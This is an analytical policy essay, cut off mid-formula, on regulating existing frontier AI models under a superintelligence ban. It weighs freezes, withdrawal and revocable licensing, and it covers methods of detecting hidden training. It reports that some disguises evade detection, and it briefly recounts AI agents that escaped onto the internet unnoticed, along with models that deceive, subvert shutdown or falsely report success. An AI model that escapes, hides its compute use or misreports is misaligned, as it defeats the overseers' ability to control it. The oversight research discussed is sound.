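MIRI's draft forbids both large training runs and research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues expect governments to enforce the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and think this is practical partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. An illegal project would need fewer of these people if it had a model that was good at choosing experiments. Inspectors would then have fewer people to interview, and there might be fewer whistleblowers.

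The experiments can be small too. Each *TasteVal* attempt used one H100 for its experiments, and the draft allows anyone to own sixteen without inspection. Running an H100 for forty hours at its top speed for 16-bit arithmetic uses about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 2% of the threshold above which training would need approval. The model choosing the experiments would still run in a declared data centre, but its requests would be mixed in with millions from other customers.

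The largest training runs of 2025 used about 500 times as much computation as MIRI's 10^24 limit allows. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, a rough calculation suggests that a run within the limit would match those models in just under six years, or just under three at double that pace. The research ban is meant to prevent these efficiency gains, so the figures describe what could happen if it failed.

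A narrower remedy would make public models refuse to help with AI research. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight *TasteVal* tasks, so refusals are at least possible, but they did the other seven. Such a rule would also have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary programming and statistics, which use many of the same techniques.

The models that speed up research most may not be public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration is clear when the data include Anthropic's internal models. Companies can also use far more computation for their own research than any customer can. An order that barred the public from using Claude but let Anthropic's staff keep using it would preserve most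 of the measured speed-up.

### How much longer the path back would be

A frozen model gives a head start to anyone who later breaks the ban. A government that left the agreement would already have a frontier model and could begin improving it immediately. Suspending or retiring the model would hardly change this, because the weights would still be in storage.

Destroying the weights would help more, but perhaps less than one would expect. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed performs about 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so it could repeat a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about five months. A million such chips would need about two weeks. Post-training would add time, and any improvement in algorithms since the original run would save some. Scher and colleagues think scrapping the chips and the factories that make them could add a decade or more, so hardware matters far more than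 weights if the purpose is to give other countries time to react.

Someone who broke the ban wouldn't have to start from nothing, because open-weight models would survive any withdrawal and existing models can already do part of the work of improving them. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can post-train an open model (Import AI, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025. By August 2026, Intology's research system Locus scored 44.7% running on Claude Opus 5. With more computation, Locus trained models that did better across the benchmark than the official human-tuned, instruction-following version of Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B is tiny by frontier standards, so this is only weak evidence about rebuilding a model like Claude Fable 5.2.

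Easier inspection is a better argument for withdrawal. Under a freeze, data centres stay busy, and inspectors have to work out whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. If every large general-purpose model were offline, a big AI cluster drawing full power would need an explanation. But if the law still allowed smaller models or scientific computing, owners could cite those uses. Inspectors would therefore get this advantage only from a withdrawal nearly as broad as the one Stop AI wants, which would be much more disruptive for users.

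### MIRI's condition in December 2026

Nothing published so far demonstrates that running a model in public use could cause a catastrophe. The 2026 incidents make this more plausible, especially if someone stole the weights, but it remains a conjecture. It is also a conjecture that withdrawing models would add much warning time while the chips stay in place.

The condition about automating research is closer to being met. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Scher and colleagues set no figure for "substantially" automating research, so whether AI that doubles the pace of progress qualifies is partly a question of wording. But they wrote that they wanted to halt progress before anyone built systems able to automate AI research, and models have come much closer to that point since their 2025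 assessment.

The answer also depends on when a ban takes effect. Lifland and colleagues now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company will probably have AI in 2027 that it would rather rely on than the world's best human researchers. A freeze in early 2027 might stop models just short of that point, but a freeze a year later could exempt the systems that MIRI wanted to prevent. Developers would probably use those systems internally first, and the systems could do research for months before any customer had access. On this evidence, a government has more reason to restrict developers' own use of their strongest models than to take older ones away from the public.

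## The case for permission that can be revoked

A freeze or a blanket withdrawal settles the status of every existing model on the day a ban takes effect, based on what people know about the models then. That knowledge goes out of date quickly, as MIRI's August 2025 assessment did. Revocable permission keeps most of the benefits of a freeze and lets officials correct mistakes, because they continue to review each model. But it needs reviewers who can recognise a dangerous model and officials who are willing to act against it even if it is popular.

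### The Sanders-Casar bill

The most ambitious American version is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced on September 3, 2026 and unveiled in full on September 23. It would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, 2026). The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work on a system and get final approval before releasing it (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

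The September 3 summary has no clause on models already in use, so the bill's treatment of them has to be inferred. The pause applies to development, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so companies could probably keep serving the models they had. Once the department opened, a company would presumably need a charter to sell access to any model above 10^25 FLOP, including existing ones. Most well-known models are above that threshold. Existing models would then have moved from a freeze to revocable permission, except for any that met the bill's definition of superintelligence, which companies would have to withdraw immediately.

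The rule for ending the pause creates some odd incentives. A president who wanted development to resume would have good reason to staff the department quickly, while a Congress that underfunded it would prolong the pause. The department also could not review the existing models until it was running.

The department would have three duties that bear on those models: monitoring frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of their life cycle, supervising the removal of such capabilities, and supervising the destruction of any superintelligence. Monitoring at every stage matters because approval before release would miss what happens inside a laboratory. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, gives an example in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and sent each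 other tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action that permanently dissolves the company. Dissolving OpenAI would cut off every ChatGPT user at once, and somebody would still have to take custody of the weights. Officials would probably hesitate to dissolve a company over a failed safety review, and the September 3 summary lists no milder penalty for companies.

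The bill had some supporters in the industry, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune.

### "Match or exceed"

In the September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The wording had apparently changed by September 23. The Associated Press described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Stan describes one that outperforms people in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

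The change in wording matters for a model such as Astra, if OpenAI's president is right that it may already be artificial general intelligence. Under "match or exceed", the ban on deployment could have forced OpenAI to take Astra down, although the pause alone would not have. Under "exceeds", Astra could probably stay in use unless a prosecutor showed that it was better than people at most tasks.

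The later wording is still vague about which people a model has to beat. A leading model may already do better than an average adult on most written tasks, but beating the best specialist in every field is much harder. With 20 years in prison at stake, a company's lawyers might tell it to withdraw a borderline model before any official asked it to.

The September 3 definition also covered a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the human level. This would include a model that needed only better scaffolding or a little post-training. The definition in Stan's account doesn't include this provision. If the sponsors dropped it, a company could keep selling a model that needed only a small change to reach the human level.

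It is also unclear whether the bill bans models with certain abilities or treats those abilities as warning signs, and this could affect more models than the change of verb. According to Roll Call, Casar said the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan, citing the bill's section-by-section summary, describes the ability to self-modify as a warning sign. A ban on every model able to deceive humans would cover practically all chatbots, since a model that can write fiction can write a convincing lie. If the characteristics are only warning signs, they would prompt a closer look at the model and perhaps a repair.

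The sponsors' documents from September 3 differ in a similar way. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office lists systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those to be banned, while in the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability.

### Removing a capability and keeping the model

If developers could remove a dangerous ability from a model, users could keep the model. Removal can mean training the model to refuse certain requests, or adding filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Both methods leave the ability in the weights, so anyone who stole the weights could run the model without these safeguards.

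A developer can also train the model further until it performs badly at the dangerous task, a technique called unlearning. This changes the weights themselves, but it often leaves much of the knowledge in place, and a modest amount of new training can restore the skill. A more thorough method is to train a replacement from scratch without the relevant data, but for a frontier model that would take a training run large enough to fall under the bill's pause.

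Some abilities are also hard to isolate. The September 3 summary gives "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks" as an example of an ability to remove, but an authorised security test uses the same techniques and differs only in that the system's owner has agreed to it. A developer could try to train the model to check for permission. This would change the model's behaviour but not its skills, so inspectors would have to judge whether it would behave the same way when nobody was testing it. Removing the skill entirely would be safer, but it would deprive defenders of a useful tool and might make the model worse at ordinary programming.

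Removal therefore looks most promising for a narrow danger, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen, and much less promising for the ability to speed up AI research, which depends on the same programming and reasoning that customers pay for. A regulator worried about that ability would have to restrict who could use the model, or withdraw it.

### Anthropic's proposal and the kill switch bill

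In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes. He wants mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, with releases "blocked or reversed" if a model does not meet high safety standards. He assumes that development will continue, but a legislator could use the same system to supervise old models under a ban.

Anthropic (2026) worked out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Every six months, each developer would publish a report on these risks. An independent evaluator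 would see the unredacted version, examine the models and publish its own opinion.

A government agency could step in if a developer skipped these duties, or if the evaluator was biased, unqualified or short of time or access. It could also step in if the developer's assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It would start with fines and a bar on deploying further models. It could restrict access to models already in use only "in extreme cases".

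Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a company that needs a charter has to persuade the department before it can sell anything. One of Anthropic's options would instead put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to persuade a court before it could stop a sale. In an emergency the agency might act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Anthropic also suggests that the agency should not be allowed to act on its own assessment of risk. If the company and its evaluator both missed a danger, officials who had spotted it could intervene only by finding fault with the paperwork or the evaluation. This protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it would seriously handicap a regulator enforcing a ban on superintelligence. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the design of these rules, and Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block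 dangerous AI* that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds partly weaken that charge, because they exempt small competitors.

The US government already has some power to cut off a model, and it used that power against Anthropic within days of the essay, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would make such a power explicit. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of any AI system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office.

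The House bill described in POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) would require developers of the most powerful systems to report incidents and to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. Throttling is a useful addition because an official who suspected a problem could limit how much a model did during an investigation without cutting off every customer.

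### Plan A

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would delay superintelligence until 2040 rather than ban it permanently. According to Axios' *First look*, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and several companies in different countries would improve their models slowly and in the open. Axios' outline of the plan includes no rule for models already deployed. Those models would presumably stay in use, since it would be strange to take them down while allowing companies to build better ones.

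The transparency the plan calls for would help anyone reviewing those models. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outside groups can check their work. Without such a rule, a regulator might decide to leave a model running based on evidence as heavily redacted as METR's on Anthropic, and outsiders could not check that decision.

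### A dated phase-out

A government could also let existing models run only until a published date. A phase-out of this kind would need at least the following steps:

1. The regulator lists the models it covers, including unreleased ones.
2. Developers stop using those models for their own AI research.
3. Developers stop taking new customers for them, so that dependence stops growing.
4. The regulator approves weaker replacements, and customers test their software on them while the old models still work.
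5. Developers close access in stages, leaving until last the users who would find it hardest to switch, such as hospitals.
6. Inspectors watch the developers seal or destroy the weights.

Internal research comes early in this list because a timetable that ended staff use last would do little for years to slow AI development.

Developers already retire old models on published dates, so business customers have some practice at switching. But they normally switch to a better model, and after a withdrawal they would have to switch to a worse one. Some would ask for more time because no approved model could do the job. The law would have to specify in advance who could grant an extension and on what evidence. Past phase-outs of other products offer some guidance on this.

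The timetable would also give a dishonest developer months or years to hide a copy of the weights. And it would leave a model running in the meantime, which makes little sense if the model is already dangerous. A phase-out suits a government that thinks today's models are tolerable but expects people to find more dangerous uses for them.

A legislator could combine this with review by making each permission expire after, say, a year. The developer would then have to show that the model should stay online, and if the regulator did nothing, the model would go offline.

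### Could reviewers recognise a dangerous model?

Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". More and better evaluators would help, but testing itself is also part of the difficulty. Testers know a model can break into a network if it does so during a test, but if it fails, they may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Nobody can safely run a full test of whether a model could overthrow a government, so reviewers have to extrapolate from smaller tasks.

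Companies might also choose whichever evaluator asked the least of them. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random. This would reduce bias, but a rigorous evaluator with inadequate tests can still be wrong.

Supporters can reply that a freeze depends on the same uncertain judgement, because it assumes that existing models are safe enough to run. Under a freeze, nobody has the job of checking that assumption again, whereas reviewers under revocable permission could take account of new incidents and better tests. Poor tests are a stronger argument for withdrawing all models than for freezing them, because withdrawing them all doesn't require anyone to tell safe models from dangerous ones.

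The comparison with aviation is also limited because aviation regulators learn a lot from crashes, which are terrible but don't threaten a whole country. If a model's first serious failure could be a catastrophe, regulators would have no such record to learn from beforehand. Amodei accepts that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon more than aeroplanes, and that governments may then need stricter measures.

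### Would a regulator ever revoke a popular model?

Regulators sometimes withdraw products that millions of people use, but they can be slow. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people and most other major aviation authorities had already acted. Airlines could put some passengers on other aircraft. Similarly, many of Claude's users could move to GPT or Gemini if a regulator took Claude offline, so revoking one model would be much less disruptive than withdrawing them all.

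That works if the fault is specific to one model, such as a habit of ignoring the limits of a test. If the problem is what the model can do, its closest rivals can probably do it too. Anthropic proposes that the agency hold equally capable models to the same standards. This is fair to companies, but it would oblige the regulator to act against all the leading models at once, and that prospect would put officials under great pressure to pass the first model.

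Politics could make revocation rarer still. The Sanders-Casar department would be cabinet-level, and its head would presumably answer to the president. The week the bill appeared, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A secretary appointed by a president with that view might never revoke permission, or might revoke it only for companies the president disliked.

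The law could limit this discretion by naming tests in advance and requiring automatic suspension when a model fails one. Courts could hear complaints of unequal treatment. Permissions that expire would probably be more effective, because the regulator would have to take responsibility for each renewal and could not keep a doubtful model online by doing nothing. But officials could still renew every permission each year as a formality, and they would be more likely to do so for models that many people relied on.

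## Whether a model's capability can be held fixed

Both a freeze and a renewable permission assume that a model with unchanged weights stays about as capable as it was when officials last examined it. The weights do limit what a model can do, but nobody reaches that limit at first, and people can later get a good deal more out of the model without further training.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and three colleagues reviewed techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as prompting, tools and scaffolding. They estimated that most of these techniques helped as much as increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. The models they studied were much weaker than current ones, so recent experiments are a better guide to how much a frozen model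 could still improve.

### Better software around the same model

A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffolding, often called a harness, runs the commands the model writes, shows it the results and controls what stays in its memory. A model can work out the right repair for a program and still fail because the harness lost track of the working folder or let the model stop before running the tests. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, blame the harness for a failure if the model found the right fix in its reasoning or solved the task on another try. An engineer can correct such faults without changing the model's weights.

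Models can now do some of this engineering themselves. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models a minimal harness and had each one improve it. Each model attempted a set of tasks, the system grouped its failures by cause, and the model then proposed small changes to the harness. The system kept a change only if it raised the pass rate on at least one of two sets of tasks and lowered it on neither.

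On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, MiniMax M2.5 passed 40.5% of the second set of tasks at first and 61.9% with its improved harness. GLM-5 rose from 42.9% to 57.1%, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 23.8% to 38.1%. All three models also improved on the other two benchmarks the researchers used, in one case by 40.6 percentage points.

A commercial product would probably gain less, because its developer has already fixed the obvious faults. The second set of tasks was also used to decide which changes to keep, which slightly inflates the results. *Raven* (2026) reports gains on all seven benchmarks for an unchanged 27-billion-weight model. Its test tasks were kept out of the search for a better harness, although one test had only 26 tasks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model builds the scaffolding for a weaker one. Under a freeze, a developer could use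 a model it is not allowed to release to improve the one it still sells.

Most of the changes in *Self-Harness* were mundane ones that a software company would call bug fixes. The models learned to create required files earlier, to stop repeating a command that had failed, and to keep their settings from one command to the next. A law against making existing models more capable would presumably forbid such changes. It would have to apply to customers as well as developers, because customers write much of the scaffolding.

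### More computation for each task

A user can also let a model work for longer, which gives it time to explore and notice its mistakes. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the budget for a task from one million tokens to ten million improved results on software engineering by about 25%.

The effect on hacking was larger. AISI estimates that the best current models, given 2.5 million tokens, succeed four times out of five on tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed at the same rate on tasks of about 14 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that increasing the tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved performance in two simulated networks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the person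 running the model.

This extra work takes little compute compared with training, and no limit on training would affect it. For a simple model with 100 billion weights, 50 million tokens take roughly 10^19 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of what MIRI's draft would allow for post-training.

Running many copies at once also helps. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, fifty attempts give a 92% chance of success. More attempts don't help if p is zero. The user must also be able to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a program with good tests and hard for a business plan.

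There are limits to how much extra computation can help. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate on its hacking tasks, so steady gains require exponentially more tokens. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work.

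Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, concluded that these gains do not defeat MIRI's training limits, at least so far. Returns diminished in every period of the data, and models trained with more computation scored higher at any token budget. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with ten times as much computation reached with 111,000. That is about fourteen times as many tokens, although Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times. Neither figure is precise, because the comparison is between the best models in each group, which differ in more than their training computation.

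The larger budget raised the model's time horizon on AISI's hacking tasks from 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated that this horizon doubles every 4.7 months as new models appear, so the gain equals about thirteen months of progress at that pace. Better scaffolding might add to it, and tasks other than hacking may behave differently. A frozen model's gains should slow as people use up the easy improvements, whereas new training runs keep raising the limit on what models can do.

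A regulator would also struggle to say how capable a model was when the freeze began. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) argues that published scores reflect both a model's ability and its scaffolding, and notes that METR treats its own published time horizons as lower bounds. If a model scored higher a year later, the developer might have broken the rule or the testers might have written better scaffolding, and the regulator could tell which only by checking whether the weights had changed.

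### How quickly a data centre reaches the limit

MIRI's draft relies on its 10^23 FLOP limit for old models, and on inspectors' approval above 10^22 FLOP, to guard against retraining. The time needed to reach those figures depends on the number of chips available. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second, so n chips at full speed need 10^23 / (n × 9.9 × 10^14) seconds to reach the upper limit.

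| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes |

Real training reaches perhaps 40% of the hardware's top speed, which would lengthen 17 minutes to 42 minutes and 73 days to six months. Lower-precision arithmetic would offset some of that increase.

The limit is a real obstacle for someone with sixteen chips, the most that the draft lets anyone own without inspection. But a company licensed to run old models on 100,000 chips could reach it in less than an hour, or in a little over a day using 1% of the chips while the rest kept serving customers. An "old models only" licence therefore does not physically limit retraining. Enforcing it depends on inspectors knowing what the chips are doing almost hour by hour, and monthly visits would leave hundreds of opportunities to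 retrain a model undetected.

It is less clear whether 10^23 FLOP is enough to improve a model much. By the rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, 10^23 FLOP would train a 100-billion-weight model on about 170 billion tokens. That is far less data than a frontier training run uses, but it is large for a set of carefully chosen examples. The draft's limit also applies to each run separately, so a regulator would need to add up successive runs on the same weights or refuse to approve repeats.

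Inference can supply the training examples. A developer could let an old model work on problems at great length, keep its best answers, and train it to produce such answers quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord has warned that repeating this process could produce steadily better models. Most of the computation might go into generating the answers, which a freeze permits, and only the last step of each round is training. Ruiloba Portilla finds the conditions for this process in place, because the cost of running a given set of tests has fallen about 73-fold a year, but could not tell from public data whether any laboratory is repeating it. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by limiting developers to approved techniques above 10^22 FLOP and including ways of generating data in its definition of techniques.

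### Telling inference from training

Inspectors can look for differences between training a model and serving it to customers in power use, network traffic and memory use. In training, chips run the model forward, work backward to calculate how each weight should change, and then update the weights. Large groups of chips repeat these steps in sync, roughly once a second, and exchange a lot of data as they do. Serving customers requires only the forward step and involves much less traffic between groups of chips.

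The cheapest way to detect hidden training uses readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on 1,404 runs across nine kinds of chip. It distinguished training from other work 98.2% of the time, but only 43–87% of the time in the hardest disguised cases. It also wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training, which would cause many false alarms in a large data centre unless inspectors combined readings over time. An operator who controls the software could fake the readings, so the method needs tamper-proof hardware that nobody has yet built.

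A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes an experiment with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. Using five-second recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. When light fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of the weights, was disguised, the detection rate fell to 48–88%, but a second test for the moment of the weight update raised it to at least 98%. The disguises they tried also slowed training by 28–69%.

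*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests an approach that suits a freeze better. An inspector records the supply current while the chip does its permitted work, and a monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different, so the monitor needs no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary inference, some only five seconds long, with a typical delay of three seconds. Detecting short bursts matters because much post-training consists of the model attempting tasks, which is inference, with brief updates to its weights in between.

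The method's weakness is its reliance on the inspector's recording of permitted behaviour. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and later fail to raise an alarm. An honest omission from the recording can have the same effect if officials have calibrated the alarm badly. Kimpson used one small model on one chip, and recordings from a single day transferred poorly to other days. A company serving dozens of models to millions of people would have far more permitted behaviour to record, and would change its serving software often.

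Inspectors could more easily put one power meter on a whole building than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated power data. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day they still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result.

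A day may be too long, given how quickly a large cluster can reach 10^23 FLOP. The simulation also gave the main training run 90% of the computing power and treated several small training jobs as normal background. It is good evidence that inspectors could catch a company building a new frontier model, but much weaker evidence that they could catch one modestly updating an old model on 1% of its chips while the rest serve customers.

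Power alone also gives a poor estimate of hidden computing, because some operations use far less energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that an operator using older A100 chips could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity. When inspectors could re-run the declared work under the tightest conditions, the operator could hide at most about 6%. But 6% of 100,000 H100s could still perform 10^23 FLOP in about five hours.

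Two other measures would help. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, suggests slowing the connections between groups of chips, which would hamper large training runs and leave inference mostly unaffected. This would do little to prevent an update small enough to train within one group, and Scher is unsure whether it would still work if methods of training across slow networks improved. Inspectors could also re-run a random sample of requests on a sealed copy of the permitted model. If the answers differed by more than rounding differences between chips could explain, the company would have changed the weights or the software. This check would cover only the work that the company declared.

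Other verification methods are further from being usable. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that a way to detect changed weights in a chip's memory might take up to three years to develop, and that checking numerical precision would not reliably distinguish training from inference. A mathematical proof that a company ran a particular model would be ideal, but one method cited by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* took 803 seconds per inference for a model with 13 billion weights.

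In late 2026, inspectors with constant physical access could probably catch a large training run, but no published experiment shows that they could catch a determined operator making a small update in a large, busy data centre. Some permitted models could therefore go offline if the coalition applied the MIRI draft's power-off rule strictly.

### Repairs and updates

Even if inspectors could detect every update, they would still have to decide which ones to allow, because a model that never changes gets worse in practice. Its knowledge stops at the end of its training, so after a few years it will recommend outdated software and misstate the law. People will find new ways around its refusals. If it tends to pursue tasks recklessly, as Anthropic found with some of its models, that tendency will remain.

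Developers can handle part of this without training. A search tool lets an old model read current documents, and filters can block dangerous requests that it would otherwise answer. But filters don't improve an agent's judgement halfway through a job, and adding a search tool makes the model more capable.

Allowing training for repairs creates the opposite problem, because the same update can improve both safety and skill. Teaching an agent to check its work before it reports success would spare users false reports and also let it finish longer tasks. Training on current software manuals would make it a more useful programmer and probably a better hacker. A rule that permits training "for safety" would allow large gains in capability even if every developer were honest about the purpose of the training.

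A regulator could require developers to try filters, instructions and search tools first. If those failed, it could allow a small amount of training, counted cumulatively for each model. With a yearly allowance of 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of MIRI's limit, a developer could still train a 100-billion-weight model on about 1.7 billion tokens, which is plenty for correcting specific faults. Fine-tuning by customers would need to count toward the allowance, since many developers sell it as a service.

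Officials could also inspect the updates. Scher and colleagues propose requiring developers to show inspectors all the code and data for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and letting inspectors demand changes or pause the run. A law could extend this to smaller updates of exempt models. It would need an emergency exception allowing a developer to deploy a fix immediately and restore the old weights if reviewers later rejected it.

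The regulator would then test the model before and after each update, with the same scaffolding and at several token budgets, and reject any update that raised its scores on hacking or AI research. Small gains would be hard to detect. If a model passes half of 100 tasks, the difference between two independent test runs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so only a rise of about 14 points would stand out clearly from chance. Several updates could each add 5 points and pass. Reviewers should therefore compare every update with the original sealed model, so that small gains are caught once they add up.

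Even with these rules, a freeze that allows repairs will let models become somewhat more capable. That risk seems worth taking to fix ordinary safety faults, because hundreds of millions of people might otherwise use a defective model for years. Broad updates to a model's knowledge are harder to justify, since search tools can provide much of the same information.

### Which models count as existing

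A freeze exempts existing models, so the law has to define when a model starts to exist. MIRI's draft uses the date of creation, which gives developers a reason to finish large training runs before a ban takes effect. If a government gave 120 days' notice, a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, nearly as much as the largest training runs of 2025.

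Training also has no single finishing date. Developers save copies throughout the initial training run and may post-train the model for months afterwards. A company could present a partly trained copy as an existing model and describe the rest of its training as maintenance. The 10^23 limit would restrict that if inspectors could enforce it.

The law could instead exempt only models that the public could already use. That would exclude secret models, but developers would hurry to release whatever they had, perhaps with less safety testing than usual. Some would offer a "preview" to a few customers and call it a release. To prevent this, the law could require a model to have been generally available for, say, six months before the cut-off. Reviewers would then have a record of how people had used it.

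A legislature can remove most of the incentive to rush releases by choosing a cut-off date in the past, such as the day the bill was introduced. Developers might still guess that a ban was coming, but they could not be sure that a rushed release would be exempt. However, the newest public models would lose their exemption and have to be withdrawn, and customers who had just moved to them would have to move back.

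Whatever cut-off date the law uses, it should require each developer to register a digital fingerprint of every exempt model before then. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the model's weights, and changing even one weight changes it, so a developer could not later pass off a better model as the old one. A developer could still register hundreds of half-trained copies and choose among them later, so the law should also limit how many fingerprints each developer can register and require developers to deposit the weights in sealed storage.

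Unreleased models would then count as new. Their owners could apply for a licence, seal them or destroy them, but could not use them in the meantime. Companies would object that they had paid for these models before the ban, but these are the models most likely to be close to superintelligence. The later the cut-off, the harder it will be to assume, as MIRI did in 2025, that existing models are not yet dangerous.

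### Which freezes could be enforced

How well a freeze can work depends on what the law tries to hold still.

| What the law fixes | How officials could check | Prospects in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No new frontier training runs | Power meters, network limits, inspectors on site | Good at declared data centres |
| The weights of a public model | Fingerprints and comparison with a sealed copy | Good for closed models, none for downloaded open ones |
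| No small updates in private | Sensors on each chip and re-running declared work | Unproven at scale |
| The developer's own scaffolding | Audits of its products | Fair, but customers can write their own |
| Computation per task | Limits on each account | Weak, since users can split up a task or open more accounts |
| The model's overall capability | Repeated tests | Poor, since scores rise with better scaffolding and larger budgets |

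A government could plausibly enforce the freeze described in the first two rows on companies within its reach, as long as it kept inspectors in the data centres. A law that required capability itself to stay fixed would fail within months, because customers could raise a model's capability by writing better software. Capability tests would be more useful as a trigger for review than as a legal limit.

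A legislator who wants a freeze should therefore choose models that would remain acceptably safe with much better scaffolding and perhaps twenty times the usual computation per task. Officials would have to test the models under those conditions before exempting them. If a model is safe only at its current settings, freezing its weights would not keep it safe when those settings change.

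## What the economy would lose if access ended

If a model would not stay safe with better scaffolding and larger budgets, a government may have to take it offline instead of freezing it. The main objection is that this would harm the people and companies that use it.

That cost is smaller than the value of everything they do with the model. They would still get some of the work done by hand, with ordinary software or with a weaker model that the law allowed. A fairer measure is

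Loss = Σ (Vₜ − Sₜ)

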